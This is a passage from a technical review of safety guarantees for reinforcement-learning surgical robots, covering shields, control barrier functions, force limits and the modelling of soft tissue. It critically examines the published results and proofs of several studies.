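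Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) extend this work in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* and give the sampled estimate a probabilistic guarantee. They report fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods on standard benchmarks and in robot navigation.

A related method starts some training episodes in regions where the policy has previously failed, and does so less often as training goes on. In their overview of environmental monitoring, Marzari and colleagues report that this improved safety and reduced the training needed in navigation, locomotion and power network tasks. It would suit tissue retraction well, because ordinary episodes rarely reached the positions where that policy failed. A simulator could start episodes with the tool in those positions, so that the policy learned what to do there before the verifier checked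 it again.

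## Filtering unsafe actions while the robot operates

Most of the policies in the surgical studies still broke at least one safety property after training with penalties or constraints. A runtime filter can make such a policy usable. At every control step, the filter checks the policy's proposed action against the safety rules for the robot's current situation. If the action fails, the filter replaces it with the safe action that differs least from it.

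Krasowski calls this kind of filtering online verification. An offline proof has to cover every state the robot might reach, and a team has to repeat it whenever they retrain the policy. An online check covers only the current state and works with any policy, so it stays valid after retraining. It can also run during training, and Krasowski's filtered policies typically learned at least as fast as policies trained to follow the safety rules only through the reward. However, the filter needs a model of how the robot moves to predict what an action will do before the robot carries it out.

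The two main filter designs are shields and control barrier functions (CBFs). A shield enforces rules written in logic, which can refer to earlier steps and to discrete choices such as whether to grasp. A CBF limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set, which suits continuous motion.

### Shields and the need for a safe alternative

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves along a line and must never go below zero. Its position is x, and each action a is added to x. Their rule forbids any step below −1 while x is below 1. They call the rule highly simplified, and it allows unsafe moves if steps can have any size. From x = 0.5, a step of −0.8 passes the check and takes the agent to −0.3. The exact rule is x + a ≥ 0, and a shield enforcing it would replace −0.8 with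 −0.5.

A shield's rules can also leave the robot with no allowed action. If the colonoscopy capsule's shield forbade turning towards any bright side of the image, and forbade keeping the heading when the whole image was bright, it would block all five actions in a completely bright image.

Logicians call a set of rules realizable if the system has a permitted action in every situation:

$$\forall o,\ \forall h,\ \exists a:\ \varphi(a, o, h)$$

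Here o is the observation, h is the shield's record of earlier steps, and φ stands for the rules. Kim and colleagues call a shield proper if it always returns such an action, and they check for this before the robot operates. The check may never finish if rules can refer to an unlimited past, so they allow only rules whose future values follow entirely from the current state and action. This requires the motion to be predictable, at least in the respects that matter for safety.

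They tested the check on a simulated wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. One set of rules prevented collisions, and another kept the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat recent actions in the same place. In one configuration, the shield remembered 100 steps and divided the possible actions into a grid of 30 cells. It always found a permitted action during 500 test episodes, but the realizability check showed that in some situations no action was permitted.

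A proper shield still depends on what the sensor detects. When Kim and colleagues took the laser readings away from a trained policy, it collided in 78% of runs. Adding a shield that still had the readings and enforced only the collision rules reduced collisions to zero, but the robot oscillated in front of obstacles and reached its target in only 40% of runs. Adding the rules against repetition raised the success rate to 47%, and choosing the safe turn nearest to the policy's proposal raised it to 69%. About 1% of these runs ended in a collision, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of sensor beams.

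### Running the shield only where the policy can fail

Checking every action takes time. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Particle World, a simple two-dimensional simulation in which an agent moves to a target. Computation took 31 to 40 times as long with a shield that enforced 1,000 logical formulas as with the policy alone, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

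Their solution uses offline verification to find out where the policy needs a shield:

1. A sampling program, ε-ProVe, divides the input region into boxes and labels each one as probably safe or as unsafe.
2. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, checks the boxes labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample in a box, the box becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 per policy in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, which costs computing time but does not weaken the guarantee.
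4. During operation, the robot looks up whether its current input lies in an unsafe box and runs the shield only if it does.

Corsi and colleagues also tried to rewrite the boxes as a compact logical formula, but looking up the boxes directly was slightly faster.

In Particle World, the shield now ran in 29% to 45% of steps, and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. Marabou took about two hours per policy, but it ran only once, before operation. In a second task with a wheeled robot, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. The researchers skipped Marabou in that task to save time, so a box labelled safe could still contain unsafe inputs, and the shield would be off for them.

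For the retraction policy, the verifier has already listed the failing boxes, so a shield could run only in those boxes. Checking the list at each step would probably take much less time than running the verifier during operation, which Pore and colleagues had planned to do.

### How a control barrier function limits speed

Let b be the distance in millimetres from the tool to a no-go zone, and let u be the commanded velocity, with positive values pointing away from the zone. The real velocity is u + w, where w is an error of at most ε in either direction. A CBF requires that

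$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\gamma b$$

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the tool gets, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge of the zone it may not approach at all.

To see why this keeps the tool outside, consider the product of b and e^{γt}. Its rate of change is (db/dt + γb)e^{γt}, which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the product never decreases. It follows that

$$b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-\gamma t} > 0$$

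and a tool that starts outside the zone stays outside. The filter does not know w, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which the error pushes the tool towards the zone at speed ε. The condition becomes u − ε ≥ −γb, or

$$u \ge \varepsilon - \gamma b$$

If γ is 2 per second and ε is 0.5 millimetres per second, then at a distance of 1 millimetre u must be at least −1.5, so the tool may approach at up to 1.5 millimetres per second. At 0.2 millimetres, u must be at least 0.1, so the tool must retreat at 0.1 millimetres per second or faster. The tool must retreat whenever the distance is below ε/γ, or 0.25 millimetres. If the policy keeps pushing towards the zone and the real error is zero, the tool comes to rest at that distance. An inaccurate model therefore reduces the working space, as an inaccurate position reading did in the induction over steps.

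In three dimensions, the condition limits only the part of the velocity that points towards the zone. If the policy proposes moving at 3 millimetres per second towards the zone and 2 sideways from 1 millimetre away, the nearest safe action is 1.5 towards the zone and 2 sideways. With several barriers, the filter solves a quadratic program, which minimises the squared difference from the proposed action subject to one linear inequality per barrier. Computers can solve small programs like this in milliseconds.

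The derivation assumes that the filter adjusts the velocity continuously, but a real robot holds each command for a short time Δt. With no model error, a tool at distance b may approach at speed γb. It then covers γbΔt before the next command, so it can cross the edge if γΔt exceeds 1. At ten commands per second, γ should be below 10.

Engineers can also use a verifier's results to decide where to put the barriers. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) collected the situations in which a navigation policy had acted unsafely in training. They used sampling to map the unsafe inputs around each one, then built a CBF that keeps the robot away from these areas as well as from obstacles. They report that, in a simulated aquatic task, the filter reduced an ordinary PPO policy's collision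 rate from 11.2% to zero and raised its success rate from 84.2% to 87.0%.

The proof is weaker than these results. Marzari and colleagues argue that the region left after removing the unsafe areas is a valid safe set because it is compact, meaning closed and bounded. But removing a closed area generally leaves a region that is not closed, and even a compact region may contain points from which the robot cannot avoid leaving it. The published formula for the safe distance also takes the larger of a distance and a squared distance, so its units do not match. Keeping the robot out of the unsafe areas also reduces its working space, whereas verification-guided shielding lets the robot enter them and corrects its actions there.

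### The Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, applied a CBF filter to surgical tasks. SSP stands for Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy. The state s is the position and orientation of the end effector, and the action a is its velocity. Because the exact equations of motion are hard to write down, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the rate of change of the state:

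$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f(s) + g(s)\,a + \text{error}$$

Here f describes how the state changes without a command and g how it responds to one. The network has one hidden layer of 64 neurons and learned from 100 demonstrations of 100 steps for each task. The researchers then measured its largest observed error in the rate of change, E, and its largest observed error in the predicted next state. The filter uses E in the same way as ε in the example above. It uses the second error to form a range Y(s) of possible states around the measured one, and requires the CBF condition to hold throughout that range.

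SSP has two barriers. The spatial barrier keeps the tool out of a no-go zone. For a sphere with centre x_c and radius r, it is

$$b_1 = \lVert x - x_c \rVert^2 - r^2$$

where x is the position of the tool. The behavioural barrier keeps the robot close to the demonstrations, since the learned model may be unreliable elsewhere:

$$b_2 = d^2 - \lVert s - s_{\text{near}} \rVert^2$$

where s_near is the nearest demonstrated state and d is the greatest distance allowed. In every step, the filter looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal a_des that satisfies both conditions:

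$$\min_a \lVert a - a_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{y \in Y(s)} \Bigl[\nabla b_i(y)\cdot\bigl(f(y) + g(y)a\bigr) - \lvert\nabla b_i(y)\rvert E + \gamma b_i(y)\Bigr] \ge 0,\quad i = 1, 2$$

The first term in the brackets is the predicted rate of change of the barrier, and the second allows for the model's error.

Hu and colleagues combined the filter with three controllers. The first, DEX, is an RL policy rewarded during training for staying close to expert demonstrations. The second, a diffusion policy, learns by imitation and produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value. The third follows a planned path by choosing velocities that reduce a function measuring the distance from the path.

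The researchers ran the tests in SurRoL, a simulator compatible with the dVRK. The robot had to reach a needle, pick up a needle, retrieve a piece of gauze or move a block from one peg to another. Each task had a spherical or cylindrical no-go zone in the workspace. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of runs with a collision, followed by the percentage in which the robot completed the task without one. The researchers ran 60 trials per cell, and the averages are calculated from their results.

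| Task and no-go zone | DEX alone | DEX with filter | Diffusion with filter | Path follower with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach needle, cylinder | 50 / 50 | 0 / 100 | 12 / 50 | 17 / 27 |
| Retrieve gauze, cylinder | 72 / 12 | 0 / 68 | 18 / 20 | 0 / 98 |
| Pick up needle, cylinder | 98 / 0 | 0 / 87 | 5 / 12 | 0 / 88 |
| Transfer block, cylinder | 57 / 32 | 0 / 65 | 10 / 65 | 8 / 20 |
| Reach needle, sphere | 70 / 30 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 45 | 0 / 100 |
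| Retrieve gauze, sphere | 50 / 40 | 0 / 82 | 2 / 28 | 0 / 100 |
| Pick up needle, sphere | 98 / 0 | 0 / 62 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 87 |
| Transfer block, sphere | 58 / 27 | 0 / 55 | 0 / 97 | 0 / 22 |
| **Average** | **69 / 24** | **0 / 77** | **7 / 41** | **3 / 68** |

Without the filter, the diffusion policy and the path follower each collided in about 87% of runs on average. The filter made all three controllers much safer, and DEX did not collide once in 480 filtered runs. DEX also lost little performance, since it completes 85% of the same tasks without no-go zones. But the diffusion policy, which picked up the needle in 99% of runs when collisions did not count, succeeded safely in only 12% of its filtered runs. The filter may have pushed the tool into positions that the policy had never learned to continue from.

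The table above omits the published table's column for success rate ignoring collisions. For the filtered controllers, that column repeats the unfiltered controllers' figures, and in some rows it is lower than the rate of success without a collision, which is impossible.

The filter added little computing time, about 2 milliseconds for DEX.

The researchers transferred the policy and the learned model unchanged to a real dVRK and placed no-go zones between the starting position and the object. DEX entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. With so few trials, the true collision rate with the filter could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). They also demonstrated a cut along a planned path on a model of a lung, where the filter steered the tool around a sphere of 90 mm radius that represented a critical vessel.

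### Testing the guarantee

Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe under the filter. The abstract reports a "near-zero constraint violation rate", but the filtered diffusion policy collided in up to 18% of runs and the filtered path follower in up to 17%. At least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed in each run that ended in a collision.

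The most doubtful condition is the error bound. The proof requires that the real error never exceed E, but E is only the largest error observed. Suppose a team measures the error on 10,000 steps, the number in the demonstrations for one task, and the next 100 steps come from the same distribution. The chance that at least one of those 100 has a larger error than all of the first 10,000 is 100 in 10,100, or about 1%. A larger error might not cause a collision, but the theorem would no longer apply.

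The filter also changes which positions the tool visits, steering it off its usual route to places where the learned model is often less accurate. With DEX, the largest error in the rate of change was greater with the filter than without it in six of the eight settings, and four times as large when the robot reached for the needle around a cylinder. In those six, an error bound measured on unfiltered runs would have been too small.

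Hu and colleagues write that the behavioural barrier keeps the model's error within its bound. The barrier limits how far the robot can go from the demonstrated states, but not how large the model's error can be there. To bound the error, they would also need a constant L that limits how quickly it can grow with distance. If E were a true bound on the error at the demonstrated states, the error at a distance d from them would then be at most E + Ld.

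The barrier may also be too loose to have any effect. The researchers set d to 0.5 without giving a unit. If d is in metres, like the path lengths in the paper, the robot can move up to half a metre from the nearest demonstration, which is more than the length of the straight test path (0.35 metres).

Model error does not explain all the collisions. The path follower's errors were about 40 times larger than those of filtered DEX when reaching around the cylinder, where it collided in 17% of runs. Its errors were even larger when retrieving gauze around the same kind of zone, but it did not collide there. The time step is another possible cause. The researchers tested values of γ from 5 to 25 on a straight path and found that the average safety margin fell by about half. If the robot held each command for 0.1 seconds, the time step of the learned model, any γ above 10 could let the tool cross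 the edge in one step.

The paper also presents positive average safety margins as confirmation that the filtered robot stayed within its limits. Each margin averages the smallest value of b₁ from each run, so a few runs with wide detours can keep it positive despite several collisions. Unfiltered DEX, for example, had a positive average margin when reaching around the cylinder but collided in half of the runs.

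Even a valid theorem would cover only the end effector's pose. The state omits the instrument's shaft and the tissue, and the filter does not limit force. The no-go zones are fixed shapes at exactly known positions. Hu and colleagues leave detecting such zones from camera images to future work.

### When two barriers conflict

The theorem also assumes that the quadratic program has a solution. SSP treats both barriers as strict constraints, and Hu and colleagues do not describe a fallback for cases where no action satisfies both.

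The one-dimensional example shows when this can happen. Put the no-go zone on the left at distance b₁, and the edge of the demonstrated region on the right at distance b₂, with positive velocities pointing right. The first barrier requires u ≥ ε − γb₁ and the second u ≤ γb₂ − ε. Some velocity satisfies both only if

$$b_1 + b_2 \ge \frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

With the earlier numbers, the gap between the two edges must be at least 0.5 millimetres wide. If it is narrower, no velocity, including zero, is safe for every possible error.

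A smaller d would keep the robot where the model is more reliable, but it would also narrow this gap. The no-go sphere on the dVRK had a radius of 40 millimetres. If it was centred on the demonstrated route, the tool had to move at least 40 millimetres off that route to get past, so a d below 40 millimetres would have blocked the way.

A team could let the filter violate the behavioural barrier when necessary and keep the spatial one strict. The robot would then keep moving, but in a region where the error bound has even less support. The team would do better to check before the operation that the program has a solution at every state the robot can reach, which is the realizability check for a CBF. If the check fails somewhere, the team can move the zone, collect more demonstrations or hand that part of the task to the surgeon.

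### Limiting contact force in retinal surgery

A CBF can also limit force. In retinal surgery, the surgeon peels a membrane a few thousandths of a millimetre thick off the retina, using forces that most surgeons cannot feel. Qin, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control Framework with Interaction Force Constraint*, built a filter for a robot that an operator steers by hand. The filter works the same way whether a person or a policy proposes the velocity.

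The barrier is the difference between the largest permitted force and the measured force F. The researchers model the tissue as a spring of stiffness k, so moving the tool at speed u in the direction that increases the force makes F rise at the rate ku. The CBF condition becomes

$$k u \le \alpha\,(F_{\max} - F)$$

where α has the same role as γ. The experiment used a limit of 20 millinewtons, about the weight of 2 grams, with k = 500 newtons per metre and α = 20 per second. At 10 millinewtons the tool may advance at 0.4 millimetres per second, and at 19 millinewtons at only 0.04.

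Qin and colleagues tested the filter by having a novice peel a piece of tape off a foam block, once with each of three control methods. Optical fibres in the forceps measured the force.

| Control method | Peak force | Time above the limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remote control | 68.6 mN | 85.1% | 23.6 s |
| With force feedback to the operator's hand | 58.5 mN | 81.6% | 97.7 s |
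| With feedback and the CBF filter | 20.4 mN | 1.7% | 343.8 s |

Force feedback alone made the operator slower but barely reduced the time above the limit, so most of the improvement came from the filter. The paper's table shows that the force exceeded the limit for 5.9 seconds, though only by up to 0.44 millinewtons, while the text states that it stayed within the limit throughout. Qin and colleagues present the fact that their method needs no safety margin below the limit as an advantage, but these results suggest that a small margin would still be useful, for example by setting the filter to 19.5 millinewtons.

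The filtered run took almost 15 times as long as ordinary remote control. The filter stopped the operator from pulling the tape straight back, so the tool folded it over in small movements. The researchers consider the duration acceptable because six robotic membrane peelings in patients took a median of 295 seconds. One novice did a single run with each method, so the experiment cannot separate the filter's effect from chance or practice.

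The condition has no term like ε to account for model error. A wrong value of k does little harm if the filter reacts instantly, because the permitted speed still falls to zero at the force limit, but it matters more with delays. The computer communicated with the robot 30 times a second. If the robot held each command for the full interval between messages, tissue more than 1.5 times as stiff as assumed could push the force over the limit in a single step. The patient's eye could also move towards the tool and raise the force without any command.

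The filter limits the force on each axis separately. Forces of 20 millinewtons on all three axes combine to about 35 millinewtons, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge could tear the membrane. They plan to compare per-axis limits with a limit on the total force, and to repeat the tests on real eyes, since tape behaves very differently from a retinal membrane.

The filter also depends on a force sensor at the tip of the tool. A retraction robot without one would have to estimate the force from a model of the tissue.

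## What deformable tissue does to the guarantee

A robot without a force sensor must estimate the force on the tissue from how far it has pulled. Soft tissue makes this estimate unreliable, so a valid proof about the tool's position may be of little use in predicting whether the tissue will tear.

### The mechanics of soft tissue

Three numbers give the position of an instrument's tip, but tissue can bend and stretch everywhere, so a simulator has to track a mesh of points. In *Autonomous countertraction for secure field of view in laparoscopic surgery*, Iyama, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for countertraction, in which an assistant's forceps stretch a membrane flat so that the surgeon can cut it. Their simulated membrane is 200 millimetres square and has 40 by 40 points with three coordinates each, or 4,800 coordinates in total. A verifier that halved the range of each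 coordinate once would have 2^4800 boxes to check.

Tissue also responds nonlinearly, usually stiffening as it stretches. It resists a fast pull more than a slow one, and the force fades when the robot holds still. Shahid and colleagues add that the stiffness of living tissue depends on direction and blood flow, whereas simulators usually treat an organ as a uniform elastic object. Stiffness also varies between patients.

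Other organs and sheets of connective tissue hold soft tissue in place. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intuition-guided Reinforcement Learning for Soft Tissue Manipulation with Unknown Constraints* that pulling and cutting can change these connections during an operation. A model that was accurate when the robot first grasped the tissue may therefore be wrong once cutting begins.

### How simulators approximate tissue

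The finite-element method divides the tissue into small blocks and gives each block a law that relates stretching to internal force. The program then solves for the positions where the forces balance. Shahid and colleagues rate it the most faithful method but too slow for the thousands of parallel simulations that RL training can use. Its results are also sensitive to the mesh, the material properties and the assumed attachments, according to He and colleagues.

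Position-based dynamics, the faster method behind the tissue retraction study, first moves each particle as if nothing held it, then corrects the positions so that neighbouring particles return towards their original spacing. A stiffness coefficient s sets how much of the excess stretch each correction removes. For a single link, the share of the stretch that remains after n corrections is

$$(1 - s)^n$$

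Iyama and colleagues set the stretching coefficient s to 0.8. One correction would leave 20% of the stretch and three would leave 0.8%, so the same coefficient can describe a soft link or a stiff one, depending on the number of corrections. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness without Wrinkles*, note that the effective stiffness also depends on the length of the time step, so the coefficient doesn't correspond to a fixed stiffness in newtons per millimetre.

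Engineers can tune such a simulator until its shapes match those of a real material, as Tagliabue and colleagues did with a silicone sheet, but the simulated forces may still be wrong. If gravity has little effect, a sheet that is four times as stiff throughout takes the same shape when the gripper moves it the same distance, but it pulls back four times as hard.

The countertraction policy illustrates the problem. Across 300 simulated camera positions, it reduced the membrane's average deviation from a flat plane from 3.6 to 1.1 millimetres. On a physical phantom, where the robot moved only one of the two forceps, the deviation fell from 0.96 to 0.39 millimetres over 30 trials. Neither measure includes force. The reward penalised excessive stretching, but by the published formula and threshold, the penalty applied only once two points were six times as far apart as at the start, and a real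 membrane would almost certainly tear long before that.

### The same pull in two tissues

Suppose a verifier has proved that the tool stays inside a workspace that allows a pull of 10 millimetres, and that forces above 2 newtons damage the tissue. Treat the tissue as a spring, so that the force F is the stiffness k times the distance x:

$$F = kx$$

If the tissue has a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per millimetre, the full pull exerts 1 newton, which is safe. If the stiffness is 0.4 newtons per millimetre, it exerts 4 newtons, twice the limit. In both cases the tool makes the same movement and the proof holds.

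A limit that is safe for both tissues has to assume the stiffer one:

$$x \le \frac{F_{\max}}{k_{\max}} = \frac{2}{0.4} = 5\ \text{mm}$$

In the softer tissue, a pull of 5 millimetres exerts only 0.5 newtons and may not expose the target. If exposing it takes a pull of 8 millimetres, the robot fails at a task it could have completed safely. If the stiffer tissue also needs 8 millimetres, no safe pull from that grasping point will expose the target, so the robot has to grasp somewhere else or hand over to the surgeon.

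The spring model overestimates how far tissue can safely be pulled if the tissue stiffens as it stretches. Suppose the softer tissue follows F = 0.1x + 0.001x³, with F in newtons and x in millimetres. A test pull of 2 millimetres would give a stiffness of 0.104 newtons per millimetre and a safe limit of about 19 millimetres. But the force reaches the 2-newton limit at 10 millimetres, and at 19 millimetres it is almost 9 newtons.

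The force also depends on speed. If the softer tissue adds a resistance of 0.15 newtons for every millimetre per second, a 10-millimetre pull at 10 millimetres per second produces 2.5 newtons instead of 1. A position limit would then need a speed limit alongside it.

Cutting can make even a limit on the total force unsafe. Suppose four equal strands hold the stiffer tissue and share a load of 2 newtons, and the surgeon cuts three. If the gripper stays where it is, the last strand still carries 0.5 newtons. If the robot keeps the force constant, it pulls further until that strand carries all 2 newtons, four times its earlier load.

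### Proofs over a range of tissue

The most direct response is to prove that the force limit holds for every stiffness in a range. The 5-millimetre limit, for example, keeps the force within its limit for all values up to 0.4. The proof assumes that the patient's tissue lies in the range and that the force law has the right form. Domain randomisation, a common technique that varies the simulator's stiffness at random during training, exposes the policy to many sampled values but does not prove that the force limit holds for values between or beyond them.

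For a more detailed model, a program has to compute the reachable set, as Ariadne did for puncturing. Engineers can keep this computation manageable by replacing the mesh with a reduced model that has only a few variables. The spring is an extreme case, with a single variable for the pull. A proof based on a reduced model assumes a known bound on the detail the model leaves out. For example, the spring gives the total force but not how much of it falls on one small attachment.

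Li and colleagues compute reachable sets for rope and cloth without reducing the object to a few variables. Their controller plans a movement in a simulator and surrounds it with a tube, which contains every state the object can reach if model and camera errors stay within given bounds. It then looks for a plan whose whole tube satisfies the safety limits. Continuous camera feedback keeps the tube narrow.

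In simulation, the method had a safety rate of 99.9% when dragging a rope around an obstacle and 100% in the other three tasks. PPO reached 96.5% and 97.0% in the two rope tasks. Each new plan took about 0.7 seconds for the cloth, which had 300 coordinates. The countertraction membrane has 16 times as many coordinates. If computing time grew with the cube of the number of coordinates, as it does for standard operations on dense matrices, one plan would take about 50 minutes. Li and colleagues also name memory as a bottleneck for larger objects.

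On the real robot, the tube depends on a measured error bound. The researchers made 100 random movements, compared the predicted next state with the observed one, and chose an error radius of 0.03 metres, which covered 87% of the measured errors. To guarantee a whole run of T steps with probability 1 − δ, their theorem requires the bound to hold at each step with probability

$$1 - \frac{\delta}{T}$$

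A 95% guarantee over ten steps requires 99.5% confidence at each step. Conformal prediction, the method behind the theorem, cannot certify more than about 99% per step from 100 measurements. At 87% per step, the allowed failure probabilities add up to more than 100% by the eighth step, so the theorem gives no guarantee for runs of eight steps or more. The robot lifted the rope over the obstacle and folded the cloth, but without the high-probability guarantee that the theorem describes.

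The theorem also assumes that errors during operation follow the same distribution as those during calibration. A new patient or a cut in the tissue could break this assumption.

### Learned models with an error bound

Engineers can also learn the object's behaviour from data and add a margin for the model's error. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Certifiably Safe Manipulation of Deformable Linear Objects*, did this for a robot that lays a cable harness over a car engine. A neural network predicts the cable's shape and tension for each planned movement. The planner accepts a movement only if

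$$\text{predicted tension} + \varepsilon \le \text{tension limit}$$

where ε is a bound on the prediction error. It also computes reachable sets for the robot arm to rule out collisions.

The researchers compared the method to two others in 100 simulated trials.

| Method | Goal reached | Stopped short, no violation | Robot collision | Cable overstretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that avoids risky movements | 38 | 30 | 29 | 3 |
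| Reachable sets for the robot only | 54 | 20 | 0 | 26 |
| Reachable sets with tension prediction | 76 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows the same problem as the two-tissue example. The planner kept the robot from colliding in every trial, but it had no model of tension and overstretched the cable in about a quarter of them.

The ε that Zhang and Li call a certified bound is only the largest error on 200 test movements, and the bound in SSP has the same weakness. The planner searches for movements with low predicted tension, which favours those for which the network underestimates the tension. Errors in use may therefore be larger than those on randomly chosen test movements. Even with no violations in 100 trials, the true violation rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence).

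Both papers mention surgery as an application, but neither covers surgical tissue. Tissue would be harder than a cable because stress varies from point to point in a sheet, whereas a single tension value can represent a cable's risk of damage. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) describes the field as still relying mainly on rewards, penalties and filtered training data for safety, with little work on enforcing limits during operation.

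### Measuring the force

A force sensor lets the robot adapt its limit to the patient. Suppose the robot makes a test pull of 2 millimetres and its sensor is accurate to within 0.05 newtons. In the softer tissue it reads about 0.2 newtons, so the stiffness is at most 0.125 newtons per millimetre and the robot may pull 16 millimetres. In the stiffer tissue it reads about 0.8 newtons, which gives a limit of 4.7 millimetres. Both limits assume the stiffness stays constant during the rest of the pull, so the robot has to keep measuring.

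Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, tested whether force readings help a learned policy to retract tissue on the dVRK. They trained two policies on 60 demonstrations by a human expert, using imitation learning instead of RL. One policy received camera images, joint angles and force readings, and the other received the same inputs without the force readings.

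The researchers made two silicone samples that looked the same, but one was almost three times as stiff as the other. They trained both policies on the softer sample and ran each policy 50 times on each sample. A run counted as successful if the robot grasped the flap, uncovered the area beneath, kept hold of the flap and did not damage it.

| Sample and policy | Success rate | Mean force, all runs | Mean force, successful runs | Peak force |
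|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softer, with force readings | 76% | 0.29 N | 0.26 N | 6.65 N |
| Softer, without | 26% | 0.47 N | 0.28 N | 7.08 N |
| Stiffer, with force readings | 70% | 0.40 N | 0.39 N | 7.62 N |
| Stiffer, without | 20% | 0.84 N | 0.42 N | 8.68 N |

The large improvement in success is convincing, but the abstract overstates the reduction in force. It reports 62% less force on the softer sample and an order of magnitude less on the stiffer one, whereas the tables show reductions of 38% and 52%. In successful runs, the force differed by only about 7% between the two policies, so most of the reduction comes from fewer failed runs. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that a policy without force readings may press hard on the tissue and open the gripper only when the deformation becomes visible in the image.

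For a safety property, the peak force matters more than the mean. Even with force readings, the policy reached a peak of 6.65 newtons on the softer sample, which is 23 times its mean force and above the clinical range of 2 to 5 newtons. That peak occurred in a run that counted as successful. The expert averaged 0.14 newtons and succeeded every time.

The study contains no formal proof, and nothing in the policy limits the force. A runtime filter like the one for retinal surgery could use the same readings to impose a limit, but the sensor sat under the board that held the silicone, which would be impossible with an organ inside a patient. Abdelaal and colleagues point to newer surgical robots with built-in force feedback, such as the da Vinci 5.

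### Attachments the robot does not know about

He and colleagues used RL to move a simulated liver whose attachments could change. The policy receives the positions of marked points on the tissue, the target, the gripper and any obstacles. It combines two movements, one that pulls the tissue straight towards the target and one that it has learned for harder situations:

$$a = \alpha\,a_{\text{learned}} + (1 - \alpha)\,a_{\text{direct}}$$

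The policy sets the weight α, between 0 and 1, at every step. In a run with an obstacle, α rose as the tissue approached it and fell once the path was clear. A separate network determines where to grasp.

The researchers tested the policy on 100 random targets at each of three distances from the training target. The disturbances came from points that constrained the tissue in ways not specified to the policy in advance. The table gives the percentage of targets reached, with distances in the simulator's units.

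| Scene | Within 0.2 | Within 0.4 | Within 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles or disturbances | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Disturbances only | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Obstacles only | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| Obstacles and disturbances | 69% | 55% | 54% |

At the largest distance, disturbances alone lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points and obstacles alone by 16. If their effects were independent, the policy would have reached about 76% of the targets with both present, but it reached only 54%. Testing each difficulty separately would therefore have overestimated the success rate in the combined case, which is the closest to real surgery.

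This study has no formal proof either, and no test on a physical robot. During training, a safety rule stops the task when the tissue stretches too far, but only after the number of unsafe steps exceeds a threshold, so some overstretching must occur first. In the simplest scene, the policy finished in less than a third of the time a human needed and moved about three times as fast along two of the three axes. He and colleagues present this as better surgical quality, but faster movement can raise the force on real tissue, and their comparison does not include force.

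Counting the targets a robot reaches does not show how many of those runs would have harmed the tissue. *SoftVTBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle soft objects, reports task success and safety separately. A run counts as safe only if the robot never drops the object or lets it slip, and the object's greatest deformation stays below a threshold set for that object. Surgical studies could do the same.

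### From the simulator to the real robot

Shahid and colleagues found seven studies that paired simulated with real results. They report that the gap in success rates ranged from −10 to 50 percentage points (negative means the robot did better in reality) and that mean spatial errors differed by at most 0.61 millimetres.

These ranges rest on very little data. Only two studies in the review's table of paired results have success rates for both simulation and reality. Success at tissue retraction fell from 100% in simulation to 50% on the robot, while success at steering a guidewire through blood vessels rose from 90% to 100%. Elsewhere, the review gives a third comparison, in which success at moving a point inside soft tissue fell from about 100% to 73%. The figure of 0.61 millimetres is the difference between the mean errors for a single target in the guidewire study, which were 3.53 millimetres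 in simulation and 2.92 in reality, so it is not evidence that simulators predict the position of soft tissue to within a millimetre.

The two tissue tasks had the largest drops, which is consistent with deformation being hard to simulate. But the retraction policy used camera images, and its training relied on a second network to reduce the visual difference between simulated and real scenes, so some of its failures may have had visual causes.

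A success gap does not measure what a proof needs either. A robot that lifts an empty gripper fails without harming the tissue, while one that exposes the target may pull four times as hard as it did in simulation. A proof needs a bound on the largest error the simulator can make in one step, and on how such errors grow. If the simulator is wrong by up to e in each step, and the tissue multiplies existing errors by L, the error after n steps is at most

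$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

If e is 0.1 millimetres and L is 1, this bound reaches 10 millimetres after 100 steps. If L is 1.05, it reaches 261 millimetres, more than the width of the countertraction membrane. If feedback brings L down to 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 millimetre. A proof for a long movement therefore needs measurements of the real tissue during the movement.

If the patient's tissue falls outside the assumed bounds, a proof that relied on the simulator remains mathematically correct but does not apply to that patient. Other proofs depend much less on simulated tissue.

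| What the team has proved | Does it depend on the tissue model? | What can undermine it in a patient |
|---|---|---|
| The network never prefers an outward move near the limit | No | Inputs outside the checked range, or retraining |
| The tool stays in its workspace for a whole run | Only through the tissue's pull on the tool | Larger position errors or drift than assumed |
| The force stays below its limit for a range of stiffness | Yes | Stiffness outside the range, changed attachments or a wrong force law |
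| The tissue stays in a calibrated tube with high probability | Yes | Tissue unlike the calibration data |
| A runtime filter keeps the measured force below its limit | Partly, through the assumed stiffness | Stiffer tissue, delays, or forces the sensor misses |

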